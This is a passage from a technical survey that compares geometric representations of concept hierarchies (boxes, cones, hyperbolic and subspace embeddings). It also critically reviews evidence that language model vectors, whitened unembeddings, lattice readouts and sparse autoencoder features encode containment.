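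With more numbers per node, the vectors caught up with most of the geometric methods. The exception was a new kind of box that learns a separate amount of blur for each concept and axis. It gave the best overall results at larger sizes, but with only 8 numbers per node it often did worse than ordinary boxes, because storing the blur left room for just two axes.

Boratko and colleagues also prove that boxes can represent any DAG, even one that is not transitively closed, such as a graph where dog links to mammal and mammal to animal but dog does not link to animal. Strict containment could not represent this graph because containment is transitive. In the proof, one concept falls under another if the share of its box inside the other's box exceeds a threshold, which is not a transitive rule. Suppose dog is [0.5, 2.5], mammal is [0, 10] and animal is [2, 20]. All of dog lies inside mammal and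 80 percent of mammal lies inside animal, but only 25 percent of dog lies inside animal. With a threshold of 70 percent, only the link from dog to animal fails.

Thresholds can even produce loops in order embeddings. Vilnis and colleagues simulated millions of random embeddings, accepted the direction with the smaller penalty for each pair, and never found a loop. They conjectured that none exists. Boratko and colleagues found one with three points, (0.5, 0.6, 0.3), (0.8, 0, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.9). The penalty is 0.25 for placing the first under the second, 0.13 for the second under the third, and 0.18 for the third under the first. Each reverse placement has a penalty of 0.36, so a threshold of 0.3 accepts the whole loop and rejects the reverse placements. Boratko and colleagues also prove that the smaller-penalty rule cannot produce loops if the penalty adds up the violations without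 squaring them.

### Predicting missing WordNet links

Scores from the two main WordNet tests are not directly comparable. In the first test, order embeddings scored 90.6 and boxes 92.2. These are accuracies for 50-dimensional embeddings, with one false pair for every true one. In the second, hyperbolic cones scored 94.4, which is an F1 score in ten dimensions, with ten false pairs for every true one. A classifier that accepts 92 percent of true pairs and 8 percent of false ones would have an accuracy of 92 percent in the first test and an F1 score of about 68 in the second. The training data also differed, since Vilnis and colleagues trained on nearly the whole transitive closure, while Ganea and colleagues used at most half of the pairs that follow by transitivity.

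The results of Ganea and colleagues do allow a comparison between kinds of cone. The table shows how many F1 points hyperbolic cones gained over two alternatives in flat space, order embeddings and cones that are otherwise of the same design. The first column is the share of the pairs implied by transitivity that training included:

| Share in training | Over order embeddings, 5 dimensions | 10 dimensions | Over flat cones, 5 dimensions | 10 dimensions |
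|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −5.2 | −10.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 16.2 | 10.4 | 4.4 |
| 25% | 10.1 | 11.6 | 11.0 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 11.1 | 10.3 | 15.4 | 12.8 |

Doubling the number of dimensions reduces hyperbolic cones' lead over flat ones wherever that lead was large. Ganea and colleagues tested no more than ten dimensions, so the lead might disappear at 50, as hyperbolic points' lead over flat ones did in Bansal and Benton's reconstruction test.

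*What Survives Composition?* (2026), a survey of hyperbolic networks, distinguishes between predicting a missing link between two concepts, placing a new concept, and generalising to a whole branch left out of training. The WordNet tests above cover only the first task, in which both concepts already have a position.

### Subspaces, a newer competitor

*Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (Moreira, Marinho and colleagues, 2025) represents a concept as a linear subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin. If dog is a line and mammal is a plane containing it, dog falls under mammal. The inclusion score is the overlap of two subspaces divided by the dimension of the one that should be inside, so it is 1 for dog in mammal and 1/2 for mammal in dog. "And" is the intersection of two subspaces, "or" is the subspace they span together, and "not"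 is the subspace of all directions at right angles to the original.

Moreira and colleagues report the best results so far on WordNet reconstruction. But they trained for that test with a symmetric measure of overlap, so the result is more evidence about proximity than about containment. Their method needs at least d² numbers to describe a subspace in d dimensions, whereas a point needs only d, so the two representations differ in size even at equal dimension. The results on negation are more distinctive. On sentence pairs with a negated second sentence, ordinary vectors scored between 49 and 69 percent on a measure where 50 is chance, while subspaces scored above 90 without training on negation.

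Subspaces need more dimensions to represent deeper hierarchies, because each step down must lose at least one. A chain of twenty concepts needs at least twenty dimensions, whereas intervals can nest indefinitely on a line. The subspace for "A or B" can also include points that are in neither A nor B, as can the cone for "A or B" when cones are in arbitrary positions.

### Properties of the shapes

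In the table, "transitive" means transitive when containment is exact, with no blurring or threshold. "Graded membership" means that the geometry itself gives a degree of inclusion, not just a penalty used in training.

| Shape | Transitive by construction | Several parents | Disjointness | Negation | Graded membership | Meaningful distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order embeddings | yes | yes | no | no | only with added probabilities, never negatively correlated | no |
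| Axis-aligned cones from the origin | yes | yes | yes | yes, by polar cones | no, but allows "undetermined" | no |
| Boxes | yes | yes | yes | as a probability, not as a box | yes | only if added, as in *RegD* |
| Hyperbolic points | no | only as closeness to each parent | no | no | no | yes, for trees |
| Hyperbolic cones | yes | yes, if the parents are close together or at very different depths | yes | no | no | partly |
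| Light cones | yes | yes, but not for every order | no | no | no | partly, through the spacetime interval |
| Subspaces | yes | yes | yes | yes, by right angles | yes | partly, through overlap |

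## How hierarchy appears in language model vectors

Researchers choose the shape of a cone, box or hyperbolic embedding in advance. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, instead started from the formula that turns a model's vectors into next-token probabilities. They worked out how concepts would have to be arranged so that adding one concept's vector changes that concept's probability without affecting unrelated concepts. In the resulting flat geometry, the vector for mammal is the vector for animal plus a refinement perpendicular to it, and the vector for dog adds a further refinement perpendicular to both.

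### Concept vectors with a length

Right angles require a way to measure angles, which the formula leaves open because of the invertible matrix A. Park and colleagues settle the choice by meaning. Some concepts vary freely of one another, such as the sex of a person and the language of the word for that person: "king" can become "queen", "roi" or "reine". A causal inner product is a way of computing dot products that makes the directions of such concepts perpendicular. To estimate one, they subtract the average unembedding vector from each token's vector and then whiten the result:

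$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,\big(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]\big)$$

Whitening rescales the space so that the vocabulary vectors vary equally in every direction. If two sets of vectors differ by an invertible matrix A before whitening, they differ only by a rotation or reflection afterwards, so the choice of A no longer affects angles. Researchers still have to assume that the angles in the whitened space are the appropriate ones for studying meaning.

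A vector for "animal" should do one job. Adding it to a context embedding should make animal words likelier, but it should not change the odds of "dog" against "cat", or of English against French. A perfect animal vector must therefore raise the scores of all animal words by the same amount. With a suitable origin, this means that

$$\ell_w \cdot g(y) = \begin{cases} b_w & \text{if } y \text{ is a } w\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

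where ℓ_w is the vector for the concept w and b_w is a positive constant. By this standard a cat is exactly as much an animal as a dog is. Park and colleagues also fix the length of the vector by requiring its squared length to equal b_w. Without a length, a concept would have only a direction, and subtracting one concept from another would make no sense. Their main theorem then says that if z falls under w,

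$$\ell_w \cdot (\ell_z - \ell_w) = 0$$

so the refinement from animal to mammal is perpendicular to animal. The animal vector is also perpendicular to the difference between mammal and fish, since a push toward animals in general should favour neither.

The theorem doesn't require the hierarchy to be a tree. In the order embedding of the seven animals, which had animal at the origin, mammal was (1,0,0,0), pet was (0,0,1,0) and dog was (1,0,1,0). Subtracting mammal from dog leaves pet, and subtracting pet from dog leaves mammal. These two vectors are perpendicular, so dog can have both mammal and pet as parents.

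A set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, forms a simplex with one corner for each category. A simplex is the generalization of a triangle or tetrahedron to any number of dimensions.

### Tests on WordNet

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma 2B and got largely similar results on LLaMA-3 8B. They used the 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts in WordNet that had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, counting a word as a member of every concept above it. For each concept, they fitted a vector to 70 percent of the member words with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, which finds a direction along which the members lie far from the average word but close to one another.

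The researchers used the other 30 percent of the words for testing. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members of a concept and 0 for other words. For most noun concepts, held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words, the average for held-out members also fell to about 0. Gemma's unembedding vectors therefore contain information about membership in these categories, and high dimension alone doesn't explain the scores.

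The researchers also added the difference between the animal and plant vectors to the model's context embeddings. This raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average and changed those of reptile words against mammal words by an average of only −0.06. The reptile–mammal changes had a standard deviation of 1.2, however, so many individual word pairs did shift. The change in log-odds equals the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two token vectors, whatever the input text, so the experiment measures the geometry of the unembedding vectors a second time and is not fully independent evidence.

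The closer two concepts were in WordNet, the more similar their vectors tended to be, and siblings such as mammal and bird shared a large component. In the shuffled vectors, parents and children remained similar because the words used to estimate mammal were also among those used to estimate animal. Siblings have few words in common, and their similarity disappeared. Sibling similarity is therefore better evidence of meaning than parent-child similarity, although it concerns distance rather than containment.

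### Invented categories

An online critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, applied the same code to nonsense categories, such as one that included toaster, penguin, jelly, cactus and submarine. The plots showed the same right angles and simplices as those for the animal categories. A commenter suspected the whitening step and expected random unembedding matrices to behave the same way. In follow-up experiments, the critics found that an untrained matrix also produced perpendicular concepts and neat polytopes.

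The existence of the simplices carries no information, because any four points that don't lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron, and four estimated vectors in 2,048 dimensions will almost never lie in one plane. The size of a simplex may still carry some information. Another commenter drew random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary and again found simplices, but their corners were nearer the centre than those of the animal categories.

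Whitening explains much of the rest. After whitening in 2,048 dimensions, the average squared length of a token vector is 2,048, and the typical (root-mean-square) dot product between two tokens is √2048, or about 45. Two typical tokens therefore have a cosine of about 0.02. This follows from the definition of whitening, so it holds for any set of token vectors, trained or random.

To see how nearly perpendicular tokens produce a hierarchy, take six tokens whose vectors are exactly perpendicular and have length 1. Let t, p and j be the vectors for toaster, penguin and jelly. We invent a category G that contains these three tokens, and a subcategory H that contains only toaster. If a concept's vector is the average of its members, then

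$$\ell_G = \tfrac{1}{3}(t + p + j), \quad \ell_H = t, \qquad \ell_G \cdot (\ell_H - \ell_G) = \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = 0$$

The refinement from G to H is exactly perpendicular to G, although both categories are nonsense. The same calculation gives zero for any set of perpendicular tokens of equal length and any subset of it. The averages also meet the length requirement, because each member's dot product with ℓ_G equals the squared length of ℓ_G, 1/3. Sums would not meet it, because with t + p + j in place of the average, each dot product would be 1 and the squared length would be 3.

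Park, the first author of the original paper, agreed in his reply that set inclusion alone produces the right angles. The paper defines one concept as falling under another when the first concept's words are a subset of the second's. The critics had also expected joy and sadness to be opposites but found them perpendicular. Park disputed this example because the critics had not estimated a vector for joy in their plot. When he estimated vectors for both, the cosine between them was 0.22.

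Park and colleagues added two controls. The first replaced each concept's parent with a random concept, which moved the cosine between refinement and parent far from zero. The second shuffled the vectors among the words. With these shuffled vectors, the cosine was still zero when the researchers estimated each concept from all its words. They then estimated each concept from an independent sample of 70 percent of its words, so that the child's words were no longer a subset of the parent's. The cosine stayed near zero for the real vectors but moved to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones.

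We can work out what these controls should give for tokens without any meaning. Suppose again that the tokens are perpendicular and of equal length, and that the parent's sample has r times as many words as the child's. If a share s of the child's words also appears in the parent's sample, the expected cosine is approximately

$$-\frac{1-s}{\sqrt{r + 1 - 2s}}$$

With a parent three times the size of the child, this gives:

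| Parent | Words used for the two vectors | s | Cosine without any meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | all | 1 | 0 |
| true | independent samples of 70 percent | 0.7 | −0.19 |
| true | no words in common | 0 | −0.50 |
| unrelated | no words in common | 0 | −0.50 |

The second row closely matches the −0.2 that Park and colleagues measured for shuffled vectors. The last row accounts for their result with random parents. An unrelated parent gives a displaced value only because it shares no words with the child, so that control cannot distinguish a real hierarchy from an invented one.

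The shuffled vectors are a better control, and comparison with them does support real structure. Even a weak shared component can keep the displacement near zero for real vectors, because similarities too small to notice between two words dominate an average over hundreds. Suppose the average cosine is 0.05 between two animal words, or between a mammal and an animal, and 0.08 between two mammals. With samples of 350 animal words and 100 mammal words, the expected displacement is −0.02, compared with −0.17 if the words had nothing in common.

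Even when the parent's and child's words are sampled independently, about 70 percent of the child's words also appear in the parent's sample. A stricter test would estimate the two vectors from disjoint sets of words. For example, it could split the animal words in half, then fit the animal vector to one half and the mammal vector to the mammals in the other. With meaningless vectors, a true parent would then look exactly like an unrelated one, as the table shows, so a value near zero would have to come from something that animal words share.

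Passing this test would not establish the whole theory. If the children divide up the parent's words, the parent's average is the weighted average of its children's averages. The dot products between the refinements and the parent must then have a weighted average of zero, whatever the vectors are. A random half of the animal words would also pass, because its average is close to that of all animals. Stronger evidence would be a dot product near zero for each child separately, which would mean that fish and mammals are represented as animals to the same degree, along with held-out words showing that each child is a category of its own.

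### Word co-occurrence as the source

Nava and Wyart accept that the hierarchy in the vectors is real and offer a simple explanation for it. Words that are close together in WordNet also tend to appear close together in text. Using English Wikipedia, they estimated how often words i and j occur within 16 words of each other, and compared this probability, P_ij, with the product of the two words' separate probabilities:

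$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

M is zero when two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and it cannot exceed 2. Averaged over pairs of words that are d links apart in WordNet, it falls roughly as

$$f(d) = 1.967\, e^{-1.235\,d}$$

which is 0.57 at one link, 0.17 at two and 0.01 at four. The formula describes averages, and individual pairs scatter around it.

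Word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, learns vectors whose dot products approximate M. If M depended only on distance in the tree, f would determine the whole arrangement of the vectors. Nava and Wyart describe that arrangement using the eigenvectors of M. Each eigenvector is a pattern of positive and negative weights over the words, and its eigenvalue measures how much the vectors vary along that pattern.

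Here is the result for a small tree in which animal has the children mammal and fish, mammal has dog and wolf, and fish has goldfish and trout. These are the four largest eigenvalues of the fitted f:

| Eigenvalue | Pattern |
|---|---|
| 3.47 | all seven words have the same sign |
| 2.71 | mammal, dog and wolf against fish, goldfish and trout |
| 1.80 | dog against wolf |
| 1.80 | goldfish against trout |

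The other three eigenvalues, between 1.06 and 1.73, belong to patterns that contrast one level of the tree with another. Nava and Wyart prove that the main splits run from coarse to fine in every tree where each concept above the bottom level has two children and all branches are equally deep. The proof assumes only that f is positive and falls with distance. The coarse splits come first largely because a split near the root divides many words, and all the words on one side are similar enough to reinforce one another.

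To test this, they sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each of 21 root words. The last two rows of the table have equal eigenvalues, so in real data their patterns can blend, and comparing single eigenvectors would be unreliable. The researchers therefore compared the space spanned by the first k predicted eigenvectors with the space spanned by the first k measured ones. If the columns of U and V hold these eigenvectors, the agreement is

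$$\frac{1}{k}\lVert U^{\top}V\rVert_F^2$$

The overlap between the two spaces is the sum of the squared entries of UᵀV, divided by k. It is 1 when the spaces coincide and k/15 on average for a random space. Both word2vec and the whitened unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B agreed with the prediction much better than shuffled vectors did. The agreement also held under a stricter control that kept each tree's 15 vectors and shuffled only their positions. Activations from the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B agreed much less closely, though still better than the controls.

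The researchers then built artificial word vectors from f alone and used the method of Park and colleagues to estimate concept vectors from them. The refinements were nearly perpendicular to the parents, as in Gemma, even though nothing in these vectors serves to predict text or to change one concept while keeping another fixed. Right angles are therefore not evidence that a model has a mechanism specifically for hierarchy.

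As a control, Nava and Wyart replaced each parent with a random concept and found values shifted away from zero. This does not resolve the objection about invented categories, because an invented category nested inside another would also do better than one paired with an unrelated parent. The test in their appendix is more convincing, because globally shuffled vectors also gave shifted values, while the real vectors stayed close to zero. But all of these estimates again used independently drawn 70 percent samples, which overlap.

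Nava and Wyart interpret the right angles differently from the critics. Random vectors can produce right angles when the categories share words, and those angles are not evidence about the model. Vectors built from f also produce them, but because related words occur together, so the structure is real even though word co-occurrence is enough to produce it. This makes word2vec a useful baseline for any readout of a language model. If a cone or box readout recovers a taxonomy just as well from word2vec, the language model may have added nothing to the statistics of nearby words.

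### Tree distances in flat space

Perpendicular refinements also have a consequence for distance. Write each concept as the root plus one refinement for every link on the way down, so that dog is animal + δ_mammal + δ_dog. If we subtract one concept's vector from another's, the refinements above their join cancel, and only those on the path between the two concepts remain. If all the refinements are perpendicular to one another, Pythagoras' theorem gives

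$$\lVert \ell_u - \ell_v\rVert^2 = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{path}(u,v)} \lVert \delta_e\rVert^2$$

The squared distance between two concepts is therefore exactly a tree distance, with each link counting as the squared length of its refinement. In the earlier example, flat space could not place three children at distance 1 from their root and 2 from one another, but the squared distances are 1 and 2 if each child lies one unit from the root along its own axis.

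For the seven animals, the squared distance between two four-coordinate points also equals the number of links between the animals in the diagram. Both numbers are 2 for dog and wolf, and 4 for wolf and goldfish. They match for all 21 pairs, even though dog and goldfish have pet as a second parent, which means the diagram is no longer a tree.

The derivation assumes more than Park and colleagues prove. They show that refinements are perpendicular along a single line of descent, such as animal, mammal, dog, but their theorem does not cover the refinements of two siblings. If half the animal words were mammals and half were fish, and each concept vector were the plain average of its word vectors, the two refinements would point in opposite directions. The problem shrinks as the number of siblings grows. With ten equally large and equally similar siblings, the cosine between two refinements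 is −1/9, about −0.11.

An exact arrangement of this kind needs one dimension for every link, so Gemma's 2,048 dimensions could hold a tree of at most 2,049 concepts. An approximate arrangement can hold a far larger tree. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma implies that 2,048 dimensions are enough to keep every squared distance among WordNet's 82,115 nouns within about 23 percent of its exact value. This agrees with Bansal and Benton's finding that hyperbolic embeddings lose their advantage at about 50 dimensions. Park and colleagues also report no connection to hyperbolic geometry in the models they studied.

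Someone who measures distances between the vectors of single words could miss a tree that is clear in the averaged concept vectors. If the dot product of two words' vectors is f(d), where d is the number of links between the words in the hierarchy, their squared distance is 2f(0) − 2f(d), which is 2.79 for one link, 3.60 for two, 3.84 for three and 3.91 for four. A tree distance would double from one link to two, but these distances soon level off, so "dog" is barely nearer to "wolf" than to "goldfish".

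### Intermediate layers

Whitening the unembedding matrix says nothing about the layers in between, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. The linear maps of Sakata and colleagues do reach those layers, because they come from the effect of a child's activation on its parent's. In the prompt "Tokyo is part of", the model computes an activation for "Tokyo" at an earlier layer and one for "Japan" at a later layer. The researchers proceed in four steps:

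1. For each training pair, they calculate how a small change in every number of the child's activation would change every number of the parent's. The result is a matrix.
2. They average these matrices over the training pairs, which gives one linear map from children to parents, Ws + b, where s is the child's activation.
3. They run an approximate inverse of this map on the activations for "Japan", which gives a direction in the space of the children. It stands for "part of Japan".
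4. To find the parent of a new child, they take its activation and pick the parent direction with the largest dot product.

Each domain and each level of its hierarchy has its own map. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method picked the right parent with an accuracy of 0.75, averaged over the five domains. A linear classifier trained on labelled children reached 0.55, even though it had seen some of the test data, and a baseline using the average activation of a parent's children reached 0.40. The researchers had removed every pair that the model got wrong in a multiple-choice quiz, so these figures describe how the model stores relationships it can already identify.

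An edit on this model, such as moving Paris from France to Germany, counts as successful if the new parent becomes more likely than the old one. By this lenient standard, 56 percent of edits succeeded. The new parent ranked first among all the answer choices in 31 percent of cases, up from 1 percent before the edit.

The gap between accuracy and editing that Qwen3 14B showed for organisms also appears in other domains. These are the results on pairs that all four models in the study knew:

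| Domain | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Edits, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy, Qwen3 14B | Edits, Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Research topics | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Persons | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Organizations | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Organisms | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

The two models are about equally easy to read, but Qwen3 14B is much harder to steer. Its predictions may depend on other directions, or on something that these directions capture only in part. In an audit, recovering the right categories from such a model is weak evidence of how those categories will affect its output.

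The information that affects predictions lies in relatively few dimensions, which differ by domain. Sakata and colleagues found that the arrangement inside these subspaces is similar across domains, but there is no single set of coordinates for hierarchy in general. The small size of these subspaces may explain why Nava and Wyart, who compared whole activations, found only weak agreement in middle layers. A small subspace contributes little to such a comparison, but a fitted map can single it out.

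Because each level has its own map, the readout's answers at different levels can be inconsistent. For the Chinese city of Leping, it gave India as the country and Eastern Asia as the region, which does not contain India. It correctly classified dolphins as cetaceans but then classified them as fish. A cone or box readout would not show these inconsistencies.

Sakata and colleagues also tested whether an edit to the direct parent carries over to higher ancestors. If an edit moves Paris from France to Germany, its continent should still be Europe, but if the edit moves Paris to Japan, its continent should become Asia. The edits changed some of the ancestors that should change and preserved some that should stay the same, with success that varied by domain and model. This test comes closer to showing containment than accuracy does, because it checks whether the model itself follows the chain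 of inclusions upward.

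## Reading containment from half-spaces and sparse features

Sakata and colleagues use linear maps to choose a parent by comparing scores, and Park and colleagues represent concepts as vectors, each with a direction and a length. Neither method yields a region, so neither can place one concept inside another. The simplest region to fit is a half-space, which needs only a direction and a threshold.

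### One half-space per concept

If a concept has direction d and threshold τ, its half-space contains every vector v whose score, v · d, is at least τ. The mammal half-space lies inside the animal half-space only if their boundaries are parallel and both half-spaces face the same way. Otherwise, some direction w lowers the animal score without lowering the mammal score. If we start anywhere in the mammal half-space and move far enough along w, we leave the animal half-space but stay in the mammal half-space.

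If the half-spaces for mammal and fish both lay inside the one for animal, all three boundaries would be parallel, so either mammal would contain fish or fish would contain mammal. One half-space per concept can therefore represent only a chain of nested concepts. The perpendicular refinements in the previous section rule out even a chain, because each one turns the child's vector away from its parent's.

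However, activations fill only part of the space, so every activation that a model produces for a mammal might still fall on the animal side even though the boundaries of the mammal and animal half-spaces cross somewhere else. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a region that matches a concept on the data and one that matches it in the whole space. A region can match on the data and still include large areas that contain no data, so containment among observed activations is weak evidence of containment for unfamiliar inputs.

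### Adding the conditions of the ancestors

A dog region that lies inside the mammal region is easy to construct. We require a dog activation to pass the threshold for dog and also the thresholds for everything above dog:

$$R(\text{dog}) = H_{\text{dog}} \cap H_{\text{pet}} \cap H_{\text{mammal}} \cap H_{\text{animal}} \ \subseteq\ H_{\text{mammal}} \cap H_{\text{animal}} = R(\text{mammal})$$

Here H is the half-space of each concept. Anything that meets all four conditions also meets the last two.

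If the seven directions are linearly independent, the boundaries of their half-spaces share a point. Moving the origin there turns every region into a cone. We can then use the seven scores v · d − τ as coordinates. The dog cone contains every point where four particular scores are zero or more, whatever the other three are. If we give dog a point with 0 in those four coordinates and a very large negative number in the other three, and place the other concepts the same way, we get an order embedding.

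The mammal and fish cones overlap, as cones do in any order embedding. Separating them requires an upper limit, such as a fish score below zero for every mammal, which turns the cones into boxes that are unbounded on some sides.

The nesting in this construction is not evidence about a model, because seven random directions with arbitrary thresholds produce the same nested cones. Evidence would come from testing whether dog activations fall inside the dog cone, which requires them to meet all four conditions. Errors accumulate across those conditions. If each condition holds for 90 percent of dog activations and the misses are independent, only about 66 percent meet all four.

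### Formal concept analysis

Instead of listing ancestors, we can describe concepts by their attributes and let the hierarchy follow. Formal concept analysis (FCA) does this from a table:

| Object | Has fur | Lives in water | Lives with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | yes | no | yes |
| wolf | yes | no | no |
| goldfish | no | yes | yes |

For a set of objects A, let A′ be the attributes they all share. For a set of attributes B, let B′ be the objects that have all of them. A formal concept is a pair (A, B) with A′ = B and B′ = A, so neither set can grow without shrinking the other. For example, dog and wolf with "has fur" form the concept we would call mammal, and dog and goldfish with "lives with people" form the concept we would call pet.

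This table has six formal concepts. The other four are all three animals with no shared attribute, dog alone, goldfish alone, and a concept with all three attributes and no objects. Wolf alone is not a concept, because its only attribute also applies to dog. Fish and goldfish are the same concept, because the table contains no other fish. The hierarchy depends heavily on the choice of rows and columns.

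One concept is below another in the order when its set of objects is contained in the other's. Any two concepts have a meet and a join, so the order is a lattice. The meet contains the objects that belong to both concepts, so the meet of mammal and pet is dog. The join contains every object that has all the attributes the two concepts share. The meet of mammal and goldfish is the concept with no objects, so FCA can represent disjointness.

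### The lattice hypothesis

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, presented at ICLR 2026 by Bo Xiong, first author of the BoxEL paper, proposes filling in such a table from a model's vectors. Each attribute gets a direction and a threshold, and an object has the attribute if its vector's projection onto that direction passes the threshold. Each attribute therefore defines a half-space, and a concept is the intersection of the half-spaces of its attributes. By the main theorem, these concepts form a complete lattice.

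The theorem is correct, but it holds for any table of objects and attributes, including one filled in at random. Xiong acknowledges in the proof that once the table exists, "the statement becomes a standard FCA result". Any evidence that a language model contains a lattice in an interesting sense must therefore come from the experiments.

These use five parts of WordNet, the largest with 7,704 concepts. GPT-4o, a different language model, proposed between 60 and 184 attributes for each part, such as "can fly", and decided which objects have them. For each attribute, Xiong fitted the direction that best separates the objects with and without it, and put the threshold halfway between the two groups' averages. A second test asked whether one concept falls under another, with WordNet as the standard. The F1 scores for LLaMA3.1-8B were:

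| Domain | Attributes, fitted directions | Inclusion, random directions | Inclusion, averaged vectors | Inclusion, fitted directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 82.5 | 47.3 | 66.7 | 77.1 |
| Plants | 82.4 | 47.6 | 63.8 | 70.4 |
| Food | 80.1 | 33.3 | 55.7 | 75.4 |
| Events | 71.5 | 50.2 | 59.1 | 68.3 |
| Cognition | 75.0 | 49.8 | 56.8 | 69.6 |

The fitted directions clearly beat both baselines, and Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B gave similar results, so the vectors contain information about these attributes. It is less clear how much of the hierarchy comes from the vectors, because GPT-4o's table already groups furry animals together and separates them from those that live in water. Predicting WordNet links from the table alone, or fitting the directions to a shuffled table, would show how much the labels contribute. The names may also help. The vector for German shepherd is an average over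 its synonyms, and one of them, "German shepherd dog", contains the parent's name.

### What the inclusion score measures

To decide whether A falls under B, Xiong doesn't check whether one region contains the other. Each concept gets a profile π, which lists its average dot product with every attribute direction and is scaled to length one. The score is

$$\text{Inclusion}(A \sqsubseteq B) = \frac{\sum_m \varphi(\pi_B(m))\,\sigma(\pi_A(m))}{\sum_m \varphi(\pi_B(m))}, \qquad \varphi(x) = \log(1+e^x)$$

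where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at zero. The idea is that A should score high on the attributes that matter for B.

With the 100 animal attributes, however, a profile of length one has entries of about 0.1, where σ is always close to 1/2. A concept with 0.1 on half the attributes and −0.1 on the other half scores 0.502 for falling under itself and 0.498 for falling under a concept with the opposite profile. A concept with 0.1 on every attribute scores 0.525 for falling under any concept.

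For entries this small, the score is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{mean}(\pi_A)}{4} + \frac{\text{cov}(\pi_A, \pi_B)}{8\log 2}$$

The covariance measures how similar the two profiles are, and swapping A and B does not change it. The direction of the link therefore comes almost entirely from the mean, which describes each concept on its own. The concept with the higher mean counts as more specific. This resembles the Poincaré embeddings, which combined a symmetric distance with each point's norm. An F1 of 77.1 on animals is good evidence that similarity and a rough measure of specificity predict WordNet's links, but much weaker evidence that the regions nest.

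### The meet of dog and wolf

The same profiles can be used to compute meets and joins. By definition, the meet of two concepts must have the attributes of both, so its profile should take the larger entry for each attribute, as in an order embedding. The paper's formula for the meet takes the smaller one. If mammal is (1, 0) on "has fur" and "lives with people", and pet is (0, 1), the smaller entries are (0, 0), which describes any animal and is therefore the join.

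For a numerical test, Xiong sampled 200 pairs of concepts in each domain and ranked candidates for their meet and join. The method beat both baselines, but every pair had a common descendant. In a tree, two concepts with a common descendant both lie on that descendant's path to the root, so one is above the other. The animal data has only about 130 more links than a tree of the same size, so most of the sampled pairs were probably a concept and one of its ancestors.

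Disjoint concepts appear only in a table of examples. The top results for the meet of dog and wolf are dog, hound, puppy, terrier and mutt, and those for horse and zebra include pony, stallion and mare. No dog is a wolf in WordNet, so the correct meet of dog and wolf is empty. These lists look like the nearest neighbours of the first word. A method that ranks candidates always returns a list, whatever the model's vectors contain, so it would also return one for the concepts that fall under both person and pest.

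### Where the axes come from

Unlike half-spaces, boxes and order embeddings depend on the choice of axes. In an order embedding, one concept falls under another if it is at least as large in every coordinate, so concepts at (1, 0) and (0, 1) are unrelated. Rotating the space 45 degrees counterclockwise moves them to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which places the first under the second. Rotating it 45 degrees clockwise instead places the second under the first.

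A readout that uses boxes or order embeddings must therefore get its axes from somewhere. Xiong uses labelled attributes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds axes without labels. It rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$a_i(x) = \max(0,\ w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i a_i(x)\, d_i + b$$

Here a_i is the strength of feature i, and d_i is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction x̂. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. A feature fires when its strength is above zero, so its firing set is a half-space defined by a direction and a threshold. In a common variant, the Top-K SAE, only the K strongest features fire, so a firing set can be smaller than its half-space.

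These axes are not unique. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that SAEs trained separately on the same activations decompose them inconsistently. An SAE also has more features than the activation has dimensions, so its directions can't all be linearly independent. This can be useful because some combinations of features may then be impossible, which allows concepts to be disjoint.

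### Containment of firing sets

With features as axes, containment becomes a matter of counting. Feature c falls under feature p if p fires on nearly every input on which c fires:

$$\text{coverage}(p, c) = \frac{\#\{x : a_p(x) > 0 \text{ and } a_c(x) > 0\}}{\#\{x : a_c(x) > 0\}}$$

Two unrelated features can pass this test. If they fire independently, the coverage equals the share of inputs on which p fires, so a feature that fires on every input passes as a parent of every other feature. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, describe a feature in an SAE for GPT-2 small that fires on 20 percent of tokens and has no recognisable meaning. Most of the interpretable features they examined had perfect coverage with it. Another feature fires mainly on expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning". Its apparent children include a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat", because the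 time feature also fires weakly on those words.

Clusters can look like parent and child because of their position alone, even when the data has no hierarchy. Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained SAEs on overlapping clusters of points in a plane, none of which was a parent of another. The region for a cluster nearer the centre covered 92 to 95 percent of its outer neighbour, compared with 70 to 73 percent the other way round.

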